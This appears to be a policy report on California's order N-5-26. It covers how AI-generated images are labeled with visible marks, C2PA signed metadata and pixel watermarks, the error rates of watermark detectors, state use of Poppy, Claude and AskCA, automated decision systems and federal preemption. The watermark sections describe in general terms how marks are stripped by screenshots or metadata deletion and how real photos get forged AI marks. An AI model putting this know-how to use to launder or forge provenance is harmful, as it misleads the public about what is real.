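Becker's argument is a good one for the internet as a whole, where labels will always be inconsistent. It is much weaker for a state agency, which controls everything it publishes and can label all its AI images. The amended Act doesn't forbid this, but CDT can no longer cite section 22757.3 as a reason for visible labels and would have to recommend them on their merits or as an industry practice.

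SB 1000 may also help CDT decide what counts as "significantly manipulated", which Newsom did not define. The bill lists minor modifications that need no hidden label: sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, format conversion, noise removal, and changes to brightness, contrast or color. A department could treat anything beyond this list as significant. But the list is based on technique rather than effect. Cropping the fire engines out of a photograph would count as minor, though it could make a controlled burn look like a disaster, and using AI to remove a speck of dust from the sky would count as significant, though it would mislead nobody.

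### Three ways to mark a picture

The simplest mark is a visible label, such as the words "AI-generated" in a corner. Because the words are part of the picture, anyone who copies the picture copies the label too. A caption underneath is weaker because it stays on the web page when someone copies the picture. Some companies use a symbol instead of words. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues note in *AI Watermarking* (2026) that Snapchat puts a small ghost icon on images made with its AI.

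Signed metadata is a record stored in the file, separately from the image or video itself. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI and Sony. A generator that follows the standard writes a manifest, a short record of which tool made the file and when. It then calculates a hash, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the content, and adds it to the manifest. Finally, it signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can later use software to check the signature with the matching public key, recalculate the hash and see whether it matches the one in the manifest.

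If someone edits the file in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new signed manifest describing the edit. ComplexDiscovery calls the design "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof". If a change isn't recorded, the file will no longer match its manifest, but anyone can delete the whole manifest and leave a file with no history. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that the content has not changed since, but it doesn't prove that the picture is truthful.

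A pixel watermark is a signal in the picture itself, too faint for people to see. In a simple version, a program uses a secret key to assign thousands of scattered pixels to each of 32 bits, then divides each set in two. It makes the first half slightly brighter than the second to write a 1, and does the reverse to write a 0. The detector uses the same key to find the pixels, measures which half of each set is brighter, and compares the 32 results with the expected pattern. Because each bit depends on so many pixels, ordinary compression usually damages the signal without destroying it. Newer systems often use neural networks to write and read the signal.

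The best-known system is Google's SynthID. According to *AI Watermarks*, by the AI consultancy DataNorth, Google reported in May 2026 that it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID. Google says the watermark usually survives cropping, filters and compression.

Pixel watermarks can hold little information. Fábrega and colleagues point out that the Act's list of required details may not fit in one. The Act partly addresses this by letting a company provide the details through a link to a permanent website, so the watermark might need to hold only an identifier. Even then, 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion identifiers, far fewer than the number of items Google has marked. If every 32-bit pattern were a valid identifier, a detector would also find one in any unmarked picture.

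The EU's code of practice of June 2026 deals with these weaknesses by asking AI providers for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark (IPTC, 2026). IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, thinks C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata. The code is voluntary, but it is probably the best guide to the "industry best practices" that Newsom told CDT to follow. It is also close to California law. In Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), whose title gets the date wrong by one day, the scholars who led work on the code's marking rules say the Act helped them define and negotiate those rules.

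The generator a department chooses determines which of these marks it starts with. ComplexDiscovery cites an August 2 report that OpenAI, Google, Adobe, Meta and Stability AI had adopted C2PA metadata or SynthID. The reporter could not find either in images from Midjourney. Anthropic has since added signed C2PA metadata to generated files worldwide, according to MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026).

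### A wildfire video loses its marks

Suppose a state fire agency makes a one-minute video about protecting houses from embers. A firefighter speaks to the camera in real footage. For the middle 20 seconds, the agency uses an AI generator to show embers blowing under a roof and setting the attic on fire. The generator puts a signed manifest in the file and a watermark in the pixels of every frame. The agency adds the words "AI-generated scene" at the bottom of the picture.

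The first danger is the agency's own editing software. If an editor joins the AI scene to the real footage in a program that supports C2PA, the program can keep the history intact by adding a new manifest that lists both sources. A program that doesn't support C2PA may delete the manifest or leave one that no longer matches the video. The pixel watermark will probably survive the edit, but only in the 20 seconds of AI-generated footage.

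The agency then uploads the video to a social media platform, which compresses it again and may discard the metadata. AB 853 will restrict the removal of metadata starting January 1, 2027. Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users will have to detect metadata that meets recognized standards, tell users about it and let them inspect it. Where technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip it. Websites that offer GenAI systems for download must also stop knowingly offering ones that omit the hidden label. Starting in 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders will have to build similar labels into new devices sold in California.

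If a viewer takes a screenshot of the burning attic, the phone creates a new image file without the video's metadata. The visible label remains because it was part of the picture, but the pixel watermark may not survive. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, common screenshot tools can strip watermarks "relatively easily", which is more pessimistic than Google's account of SynthID. Both could be right, since watermarks and screenshots vary. A sharp, full-size image preserves much more of the watermark's signal than a thumbnail.

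| After this step | Visible label | Signed metadata | Pixel watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing with C2PA support | Remains | Remains, with a record of the edit | Probably remains |
| Editing without C2PA support | Remains | Missing or invalid | Probably remains |
| Upload to a platform that compresses video | Remains | Often missing | Probably remains |
| Screenshot | Remains if it is in the shot | Missing | Uncertain |
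| Cropping out the label | Missing | Missing | Uncertain |
| Redrawing the picture with another AI tool | Probably missing | Missing | Probably missing |

If the viewer posts the screenshot with the words "Happening now in Sonoma", the visible label is the only mark likely to stop a frightened neighbor from believing it. The label would not have worked if the agency had put it in the closing credits or in an easily cropped corner. A determined hoaxer could still paint over it, but most people who share an alarming picture would not go to that trouble.

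### How often would a detector be wrong?

To recognize a damaged watermark, a detector has to accept an imperfect match. Suppose it reports a match when at least 28 of a watermark's 32 bits are correct. An unmarked picture matches each bit by chance half the time. Of the roughly 4.3 billion possible 32-bit patterns, 41,449 have four or fewer wrong bits, so the detector will wrongly accept about one unmarked picture in 100,000.

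That is a small risk for one suspicious photograph, but if a state archive or a social media company ran the detector on ten million unmarked images, it would wrongly flag about 97 of them. A stricter detector would wrongly flag fewer images but miss more real watermarks. The next table assumes a screenshot has flipped each bit with a probability of 10%.

| Matching bits required | False matches in ten million unmarked images | Share of damaged watermarks found |
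|---|---|---|
| 28 of 32 | About 97 | 79% |
| 30 of 32 | About 1 | 37% |
| 32 of 32 | Almost none | 3% |

How much 97 false matches matter depends on the number of correct matches. If the ten million images also included 1,000 damaged AI images, the 28-bit detector would find about 790 of them, and roughly one flag in nine would be false. An agency that relied on these flags to publicly accuse residents of submitting fake damage photos would soon accuse an honest resident.

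Lengthening the code to 64 bits and requiring the same share to match (56 bits) greatly reduces the chance of a false match, to about one in 3.6 billion. The detector still finds about as many damaged watermarks, but the signal needs more room in the picture. These figures assume that the bits are independent, like separate coin tosses, which may not be quite true of real photographs.

Each company's tool recognizes only that company's output, so checking a picture more widely means using several tools, and each one adds a chance of a false match. If ten tools each wrongly flag one unmarked picture in 100,000, together they would wrongly flag about one in 10,000. If no tool finds a mark, the picture could still come from a generator that doesn't add one, or someone could have removed it.

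### Real pictures with false marks

False matches can occur by chance, but people can also cause them. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, someone can feed a real photograph into a GenAI system that returns it unaltered except for a watermark. A detector will then correctly report that the genuine photograph carries an AI mark.

This attack could do more harm to a fire agency than a missing watermark would. Suppose the agency posts a real photograph of a blocked evacuation road. An attacker runs it through an AI generator, reposts the watermarked copy and invites people to check it with the generator company's official tool. Some residents might conclude that the agency faked the road closure and try to drive through.

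Fábrega and colleagues describe a more technical form of forgery, in which an attacker with enough watermarked content learns to put the same watermark on other images. They write that the vast majority of current methods are vulnerable to this. An offensive image with a company's watermark is therefore poor evidence that the company's model made it. A company also usually cannot prove that it made an image by producing a key that detects a watermark in it, because for most systems someone can construct a key to fit any given image.

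An agency's best defense is to sign its real pictures as well. If the original photograph of the road carries the agency's C2PA signature, a reporter can confirm where it came from and compare it with the marked copy. Fábrega and colleagues cite a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that many users would struggle to manage their own keys and certificates. A state with a central technology department is better placed than most to manage them. The directive covers only AI-generated or manipulated content, so CDT would have to go slightly beyond it to recommend signatures for authentic footage.

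Newsom has also signed a measure "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark," according to *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published the day SB 1000 became law. How much the ban helps will depend on its exceptions. Fábrega and colleagues found seven bills with similar bans and warn that a broad one could criminalize people who compress an image or researchers who test whether a watermark can survive an attack.

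### What lawmakers ask for and what watermarks can do

Fábrega and colleagues collected 49 documents on marking AI content from January 2022 to January 2025, mostly from the United States. Forty-three were bills or laws, of which only seven had been enacted, including California's Act. Two researchers labeled each document by what it covered, who had to act, which techniques it allowed and which properties it required. Their agreement was 0.86 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect.

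They found that lawmakers usually demand results that no current technique can guarantee. All 14 bills that required AI companies to mark their systems' output applied the rule to every output. Researchers promise a watermark only under certain conditions, because some outputs leave no room for one. Only two of the 14 bills, both from California, had any provisions on how people would detect an invisible mark. One of them was the AI Transparency Act.

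The Act's standard for durability is vague. A mark must be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but developers can't tell from this which changes it must survive or how often. A mark may survive cropping but fail under compression, or the reverse, and making it stronger can make the image look worse. Robustness, or how well a mark survives changes, was the only technical property that any of the 43 bills addressed, and ten, including California's, did so in general terms. *SoK* (2024), a review of watermarking research, also criticized such laws as vague and included California's among its examples.

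SB 1000 came after the period that Fábrega and colleagues studied and fixes some of what they criticized. It exempts minor edits and requires hidden labels to work with widely recognized standards, but it still has no robustness test and no rule on forged marks. It also doesn't solve the problem of watermarking open models, which anyone can download and change. Fábrega and colleagues write that every existing watermark for these models is trivial to remove, and it is unclear whether anyone can make a better one.

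CDT could be more specific than the Legislature, because guidance is easier to revise than a statute. It might tell departments to use a tool only if its watermark can still be read after a social media upload, a phone screenshot and a crop to half the picture. Staff could test this in an afternoon with the company's free verification tool. A study for the European Commission (2026) on images and video contains a fuller set of criteria that CDT could use: effectiveness, interoperability, robustness, reliability and accessibility.

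### What a department could do now

A department does not need to wait for CDT to start labeling. For realistic AI scenes, it could put a visible label across part of the picture, where it is hard to crop out, and keep it there for the whole scene. An AI-generated cartoon of a bear with a fire hose also falls within the directive, but it needs less labeling because nobody will mistake it for news. The word "appropriately" gives CDT room to make that distinction. The test for a manipulated photograph should be whether the change could give a reasonable viewer a false idea of what happened. Fábrega and colleagues found versions of this test in 15 of the bills they studied.

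The department should also choose generators that add both signed metadata and a pixel watermark, and make sure that its website does not remove the metadata when it shrinks images for phones. It could keep the original file on that website and link to it from every social media post. Anyone who doubted a copy could then compare it with the original, even if the platform had removed or damaged the marks.

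Staff should check the metadata before they publish it. A photograph's metadata can include the exact location where it was taken or the name of the person who edited it, which could endanger a domestic violence shelter or an undercover investigator. A mark can also reveal a disability. Disability Rights California told legislators that people with conditions such as ALS use AI voices in place of their own, and that labeling their speech as synthetic would misrepresent it. SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. If an official with ALS uses such a voice to present the wildfire video, the label should make clear that it refers to the burning attic and not to the official's voice.

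## How is California expanding its own use of generative AI?

The order's fourth directive concerns the state's own employees and websites, unlike most of the order, which deals with the companies that sell AI. Under this directive, Newsom gave GovOps and its departments six tasks, several of which the state had already started.

| Task | Before the order | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give staff access to vetted tools | A pilot of Poppy, the state's own assistant, and several ways to buy commercial tools | Poppy available statewide, and Anthropic's Claude at half price |
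| Share best practices | Two groups for sharing advice already existed | Unclear what new advice they have shared |
| Update the State Digital Strategy | An existing strategy | Unclear whether GovOps has updated it |
| Build a pilot organized by life event | A prototype that grew out of the 2025 wildfire response | AskCA, introduced on September 9 |
| Expand training | More than 20 AI courses | Free training from Anthropic for agencies that buy Claude |
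| Publish a data minimization toolkit | General privacy laws and policies | Unclear whether GovOps has published it |

### Poppy, the state's own assistant

State employees could get commercial AI tools well before the order. In July 2025, the California Department of Technology's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* explained how departments could buy products such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. That September, the department began testing Poppy, which puts ten popular models on one platform, according to Government Technology's *CDT's AI Assistant, Poppy, Goes Mainstream*. Employees use it to draft documents, analyze data and research policy. Poppy detects personal information automatically, and the models' developers cannot train on what employees type.

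StateScoop reported that the pilot was free but limited each agency to 100 users. The California Department of Technology's *Poppy* page puts pilot participation at more than 2,800 employees in 67 departments, while its July 1 announcement, *Poppy* (2026), gives more than 2,700 in over 70. These numbers don't show how often people used Poppy or whether it saved them time. All departments have been able to join since July 1, and since September 2 they have been able to request their own versions and choose the models in them.

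In its budget request, *Poppy* (2026), the California Department of Technology (CDT) asked for $1 million to run the Poppy assistant in 2026–27. That would be about $370 for each person in the pilot, or $37 if ten times as many people used it. CDT argued that departments building their own assistants would each pay the same setup costs and might configure security badly. It presented Poppy as a result of Newsom's 2023 order, so little of the credit belongs to N-5-26.

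### Claude at half price

On June 29, 2026, two days before Poppy became available statewide, Newsom announced an agreement with Anthropic. State agencies can buy employee accounts for Claude at a 50% discount, and cities and counties get the same offer. Anthropic also provides free training, and its developers advise agencies on fitting Claude into their work. *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (California Governor's Office, 2026) does not give the price per account, the number of accounts or the length of the discount, all of which are needed to estimate what the state will spend.

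Agencies buy Claude through Statewide Information Technology Shared Services (SITeS), a set of contracts that the California Department of Technology (CDT) negotiates in advance, so a department fills in an order form instead of negotiating its own terms. CDT opened the contracts on the day of Newsom's announcement. CDT's *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026) describes them as suited to low-risk office work.

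The California Department of Technology (CDT) also reduced the paperwork. Under its *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, departments under the governor still complete a GenAI risk assessment, but for low-risk uses they keep the form on file instead of sending it to CDT. CDT still reviews riskier uses. It encourages cities and counties to assess the risks but does not require them to.

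In June, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was already using Claude to improve customer service and shorten waits, and the Department of Health Care Services was using it for internal work in running Medicaid. CDT and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services were using it to find and patch flaws in state software. These uses sound more sensitive than drafting memos, and state rules make the health department's use high risk if it involves patients' records. The agencies were using Claude before the SITeS contracts opened, so they had presumably bought it some other way.

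The contract probably resulted from an open competition, although the governor's office did not say so. In December 2025, CDT invited companies to submit proposals and negotiate SITeS contracts for GenAI productivity tools, according to *Invitation to Negotiate (ITN)* (2025) on BidPulsar, a bid-listing site. CDT postponed the January deadline several times, and BidPulsar lists the final deadline as March 31, the day after Newsom signed N-5-26. The notice does not name Anthropic, but Claude is the kind of product CDT wanted, and the state sells it through the same program.

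The agreement came a month before DGS and CDT had to recommend certifications for AI vendors. Anthropic therefore won a statewide contract before the state had decided what AI vendors should attest to, and a new certification might not apply to Anthropic until the company next sought state business.

Other suppliers now have statewide contracts too. By early November, the California Department of Technology's *CDT Procurement Exchange* offered six general productivity tools from six suppliers. Its front page does not name the tools or give their prices, and it is unclear whether any supplier matches Anthropic's discount and free training. California State University has a separate contract with OpenAI, which costs $13 million a year for 675,000 users, according to LAist. That is about $19 a year per user, though many are students who may rarely log in.

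The most obvious objection to the Anthropic deal is that the state could become dependent on one company. Employees who learn on Claude, in courses taught by Anthropic, will be reluctant to switch if the price goes up. CDT seems aware of the problem, because it promoted Poppy as an alternative to "AI deployments that rely on a single vendor". The deal also has a political drawback. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* that California chose a company that the federal government was treating as a supply-chain risk.

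### AskCA and the life-event pilot

The life-event pilot is the clearest result of the directive. Newsom asked for an app or website that used GenAI to organize government services around events such as a disaster, a new business or a job search. On September 9 he introduced AskCA, a prototype by the Office of Data and Innovation, and his office attributed it to the March order. The announcement came six weeks after the deadline, but the agencies may still have met it, because the order only required them to develop a pilot and people had been testing the prototype before the announcement.

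AskCA is most useful when a problem involves several agencies. Someone whose house has burned down may need debris removal from the county, a replacement driver's license from the state and aid from the federal government. The person types or speaks a description of the situation, and AskCA searches official state, federal and county sources and replies with steps and links, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California government AI assistant*. Searching official pages should reduce invented answers, but AskCA can still misstate what a page says or use an outdated one. Staff review conversations to catch errors.

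AskCA's early testers included more than 140 wildfire survivors and recovery leaders, a dozen job seekers and more than 100 general users, according to *Government, made easier. Governor Newsom introduces AskCA, a new AI-powered tool* (California Governor's Office, 2026). The office did not say how many of the testers' questions AskCA answered correctly. U.S. Digital Response, a nonprofit, and Stanford's RegLab are helping to measure its performance. AskCA uses Claude, and Anthropic gives the state "strategic guidance" on the project, so an outside evaluation matters more than usual.

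CalHR planned to put the same technology on the state's jobs website on September 30. Applicants would upload a résumé and get a list of suitable state jobs, and the tool would not store their personal information. This is a fairly safe way to begin, because the tool suggests jobs and does not choose whom to hire. But a bad match could discourage a qualified person from applying without CalHR knowing.

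StateScoop's *California launches AI assistant to help residents navigate state services* says the next test is whether AskCA can connect people with services and not just retrieve information. That would be much harder, because submitting an application would require AskCA to confirm who the person is, handle private records and work with many departments' computer systems.

### Training, strategy and shared advice

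The state had developed more than 20 AI courses for employees before the order, including a five-course certificate and boot camps, according to PSHRA's *California Launches AI Initiatives Geared Toward Improving Government Services*. In June 2026 the governor's office still gave the total as "over 20". Anthropic's free training fits Newsom's request for partnerships with industry, but it is unclear how many employees have taken it. A vendor's course is also likely to be better at teaching people how to use the product than when to avoid it.

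Newsom also told GovOps to use the State Technology Council and the AI Community of Practice to spread advice on buying and adopting AI responsibly. That instruction is loose enough that one well-attended meeting might satisfy it. The updated State Digital Strategy must identify where GenAI could improve the state's performance, openness and services. In its Poppy request, CDT cited the goals of a plan called Envision 2026. The plan's name suggests the state would soon have needed to replace it anyway.

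### Less data on a benefits form

Newsom asked for a data minimization toolkit with best practices, templates, contract provisions and checklists for reviewing programs. Data minimization means collecting only the personal information a task requires, sharing it with as few people as possible and deleting it when the task is done. GovOps and its departments must also help some departments that collect sensitive data use the toolkit. The order requires the agencies to publish the toolkit, but not the recommendations on certifications.

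Suppose a department gives grants to households that lost income in a flood. An adult must apply, the home must be in the flooded area, and the household's income must be below a limit that depends on its size. The department has adapted an old form, and a reviewer checks what each question is for.

| Question on the old form | Why the department asks | Minimized version |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | To confirm that the applicant is an adult | "Are you 18 or over?" |
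| Name and birth date of everyone at home | To find the right income limit | Number of people at home |
| Three months of bank statements | To check income | Recent pay stubs, deleted after staff record the amount |
| Bank account number | To pay the grant | The same question, but only after approval |
| Medical conditions | No reason; the question came with the old form | Removed |

The department then adds a chatbot that tells people whether they are likely to qualify. The chatbot needs to know only whether the applicant is an adult, whether the home is in the flooded area, how many people live there and what they earn. The website can use the address to check whether the home is in the flooded area and send the model a yes or no. The contract can require the vendor to delete each conversation after 30 days. Anyone who steals the vendor's records would get household sizes and incomes without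 names, though a household of nine in a small town might still be easy to identify.

This would also save the department some trouble, because a chatbot that never receives personal information might get a lower risk rating. The department would still have to stop people from typing in their names, perhaps by offering menus instead of a text box.

If the department doesn't collect birth dates or full names, it will find it harder to spot two applications from the same household. It also can't tell whether the chatbot gives worse answers to older people. A voluntary survey, stored separately from the applications, would partly solve that problem.

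Baker Botts expects the toolkit to show what regulators will look for in private companies. It may, but GovOps does not enforce privacy law against companies in general. The contract provisions would affect vendors more directly, because a department could put them in its next contract.

### Asking Californians about AI and work

The Engaged California consultation on AI and jobs, which Newsom announced with the order, opened in May. Participants discuss their views with other residents to try to find common ground. The state modeled the program on digital democracy projects in Taiwan, according to *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026). An earlier round on rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires drew 2,500 comments over six months, and in another the state asked its employees how to make government more efficient.

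Participants volunteer, so the results can't show what share of Californians hold a given view, as a random survey could. Their discussions can show why people disagree and which proposals opponents might accept. On September 9 the governor's office still described the AI round as under way and gave no turnout or findings. Without waiting for the results, Newsom ordered agencies in May to plan for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and in September he signed several laws on AI at work.

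The state also uses AI to turn the comments into policy recommendations, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*. The governor's office has said that Claude helps run Engaged California, without specifying which rounds. If Claude summarizes what residents think about AI, the state is relying on a product whose maker has a large stake in the findings. Publishing the comments with names removed would let outsiders repeat the analysis with a different model.

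### Who checks the state's own systems?

A 2023 law, AB 302, requires the California Department of Technology to report every year on the state's high-risk automated decision systems. These systems assist or replace human decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, such as decisions about jobs, housing, education, credit, health care or criminal justice. State agencies reported none in the first year, but the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six in use.

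| System and user | What it does | How someone can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, prisons and parole | Suggests rehabilitation programs | Staff can override the result |
| California Static Risk Assessment, prisons and parole | Predicts whether someone will face a felony arrest within three years of release | By appealing to the county that reported the criminal record |
| Parole violation and discharge tool, parole | Recommends penalties and whether to end parole | Agents can override it if they give reasons |
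| Proctorio, California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | Students can appeal |
| Turnitin, California State University | Estimates whether AI wrote an essay | A person reviews each flag before any discipline, and students can appeal |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection, unemployment office | Ranks unemployment claims by risk of fraud | Staff review the result, and claimants can go before a judge |

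The count changed because CDT examined the agencies' answers more closely and met with agencies to question them, not because the state had just bought six systems. The prisons had used COMPAS for at least a decade, CalMatters reported in June. CDT asked whether the automated features were switched on, whom they affected and how staff used the output. Six agencies then withdrew seven systems that they had first reported as high risk, and CDT agreed with them. The Department of Finance, for example, concluded that its software for analyzing bills did not materially affect any individual.

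CDT surveyed 182 state agencies, and each one decides for itself whether a system is high risk. An agency that wrongly reports having no high-risk systems may avoid the closer questioning. The law also does not cover the courts or the University of California.

Some of the safeguards in the inventory are weak. The prison department cannot change an automated risk score, even though the highest score keeps a person out of its community reentry programs and leads to stricter parole supervision. The same score feeds into the tool that recommends parole penalties, so one mistake in a criminal record can count against someone twice. California State University acknowledges studies in which AI-writing detectors wrongly flagged students, especially those whose first language is not English.

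The unemployment office wrote that it would investigate any bias it detected in its fraud software, but it did not report a specific test for bias. That is not enough given the office's history. CalMatters cites a finding by the state's Legislative Analyst that a fraud detection system led the office to pause benefits for 600,000 people in the last week of 2020.

The inventory covers very little of the GenAI described above. It lists only two generative tools, one for checking cannabis packaging, which is still in development, and one for screening job applications, which the university has abandoned. CalMatters noted that it omits Poppy and the state's GenAI pilots for business taxes and homelessness services. Most of these probably fall outside the legal definition, since tasks like drafting a memo don't involve making decisions about people. But an employee could use the same assistant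 to summarize a claimant's file and then rely on the summary.

For the other GenAI tools, the main check is the risk assessment, which the state keeps confidential. CDT also has to judge its own work. It built Poppy, rated it a moderate risk and decided that the tool did not need the state's full process for approving technology projects. Those decisions may be right, but an outside review would make them easier to trust.

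### Should the state go faster or slower?

CDT's best argument for moving quickly is that employees will use AI whether or not the state supplies it. A worker who pastes a confidential letter into a free chatbot creates a bigger risk than one who uses Poppy. Buying centrally also saves dozens of departments from negotiating separately. Residents may benefit too. StateScoop reports that an AI pilot at Nebraska's motor vehicle department sent people to online services more than 3,400 times and cut calls by 20% in some areas.

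California has published much less evidence about its own tools. In August, the California Governor's Office's *California's latest efficiency wins include access to life-saving heat tools* (2026) again listed the agencies using Claude but gave no results for any of them. The state can evidently measure small improvements, since the same announcement reported that 15,000 businesses had saved 900 hours in total, or less than four minutes each, by using a short online tax form.

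Unions have pressed for firmer rules. In September, Newsom signed limits on using AI to fire, overrule or monitor workers, but he gave unions only part of what they wanted (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*). SB 1248, which would have stopped state employees from basing decisions solely on automated systems, had died in the Legislature in May.

The obvious worry for state employees' unions is job losses. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) promises that AI will "support and not replace" public employees, but a press release does not stop a department from leaving positions unfilled once software does part of the work. A labor relations officer must review each full GenAI risk assessment, which gives departments a chance to notice such effects early. However,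 that officer works for management, and the unions have no guaranteed role in the review.

Caution also makes more sense where errors are harder to notice. An employee can see at once whether Claude has shortened a memo well, but a Medicaid office that uses it to sort cases may not notice for months that it handles one group badly. The DMV could run a simple trial before it buys more seats, giving Claude to a randomly chosen half of its offices and comparing waiting times, errors and complaints with the other half.

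## Can the federal government override the order?

President Trump cannot cancel N-5-26, or any purchasing rules that follow from it, by executive order. Congress could override some of those rules by passing a law, and a court could strike down any that conflict with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. But California is not known to have adopted a certification or an exclusion rule under N-5-26, so for now there is little to challenge in court.

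### Trump's campaign against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (The White House, 2025). He called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told federal officials to act against the most "onerous" state laws until Congress created one.

Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. She did so in a memo of January 9, 2026 (Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026)). The Commerce Department had to publish a list of onerous state AI laws and make the states on it ineligible for the part of federal broadband money that does not pay for building networks. Other agencies had to consider limiting certain grants to states that had no conflicting AI law or agreed not to enforce it while they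 received the money. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs".

Finally, he asked two advisers to draft a law preempting state AI laws, with some exceptions, including "State government procurement and use of AI".

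The resulting proposal, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out on March 20, ten days before Newsom signed N-5-26. It asks Congress not to preempt state requirements governing "a state's own use of AI", including use through procurement. This exception is narrower than Trump's original wording. A rule that the state's benefits chatbot must protect claimants' data clearly concerns the state's own use. Procurement can also involve asking how the chatbot's developer stops other customers from making abusive images, which has little to do with the state's own use. The framework would also bar states from penalizing developers for crimes others commit with their models, so a strict certification on misuse might be preempted despite the exception.

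The exception also applies only to the proposed law. Trump did not tell the task force to leave purchasing rules alone, or the Commerce Department to keep them off its list.

### Newsom's order as a political answer

Newsom's office presented N-5-26 as a rebuke to Washington. In its press release, the office accused the Trump administration of "contracting missteps" and of trying to make companies violate their users' privacy and civil rights, apparently a reference to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Newsom said that people in Washington were "creating contracts in the shadow of misuse". The release doesn't mention preemption, Trump's December order or the March framework.

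Purchasing was a cautious area in which to challenge the federal government over AI, since the White House had just told Congress to leave much of it to the states. It is unclear whether Newsom chose it for that reason. Ropes & Gray attributes the order to federal gridlock, which has left states room to make their own AI policy. It notes that Colorado, Texas and Utah have also passed or considered AI laws.

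### Bills in Congress

Congress had rejected preemption before Trump signed his order. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, reports at least two failed attempts to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. One, a proposal to add preemption to the 2025 defense bill, failed after opposition from both parties, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

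Later proposals paired preemption with federal duties for AI companies:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would preempt less than the White House wants. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* explains that it leaves generally applicable state laws alone, though some of its parts have their own preemption clauses.
- In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft with a three-year limit on preemption (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). States could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" during that time, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
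- On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports at the largest AI developers, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes.
- In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

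As of early December 2026, none of these is known to have become law. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but warned that doing so might take a while. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections but thinks the results could bring a federal standard.

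The effect of any such law on N-5-26 would depend on how the law defined its terms. A ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" would probably not cover a certification about how a vendor protects the state's data. It might cover a certification about how the vendor chose its training data, if the state refused to buy from companies based on their answers.

### Lawsuits over state AI laws

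The federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order was apparently in Colorado, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to block the state's law on "algorithmic discrimination", and the Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affect racial groups or the sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

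The Justice Department is not known to have sued over any California AI law, but xAI has. In *xAI v. Bonta*, it is challenging AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. A federal judge refused to block the law during the case, and xAI appealed that decision to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court had not ruled by November 28 (Popular AI (2026), *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). California argues that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in informing the public (Law360, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, also argued for greater transparency in a July brief (Knight Institute (2026), *xAI v. Bonta*).

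California can afford a legal fight with the federal government. The Legislature set aside up to $25 million for such disputes, and the state's lawyers had received $19.2 million by August, according to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill X1-1 Annual Report* (2026).

### What can displace a state rule?

Under the Supremacy Clause, the US Constitution, federal laws made under it and treaties override conflicting state law. The clause does not list executive orders, which a president, like a governor, uses to instruct the officials who work for him. A president's order can displace state law only if Congress or the Constitution has given the president power over the subject, and Congress has passed no general law on AI that grants this power.

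| Federal action | Can it displace a California purchasing rule? |
|---|---|
| Executive order or policy framework | No, unless it rests on a power that Congress or the Constitution gave the president |
| Task force lawsuit | Only if a court finds that the rule violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute |
| Threat to withhold grants | No, but the state may lose money if it keeps the rule and the condition is lawful |
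| FTC policy statement | No. It gives the agency's view of a statute, and courts can disagree |
| FCC disclosure standard | Only if Congress gave the FCC authority over AI models, which is doubtful |
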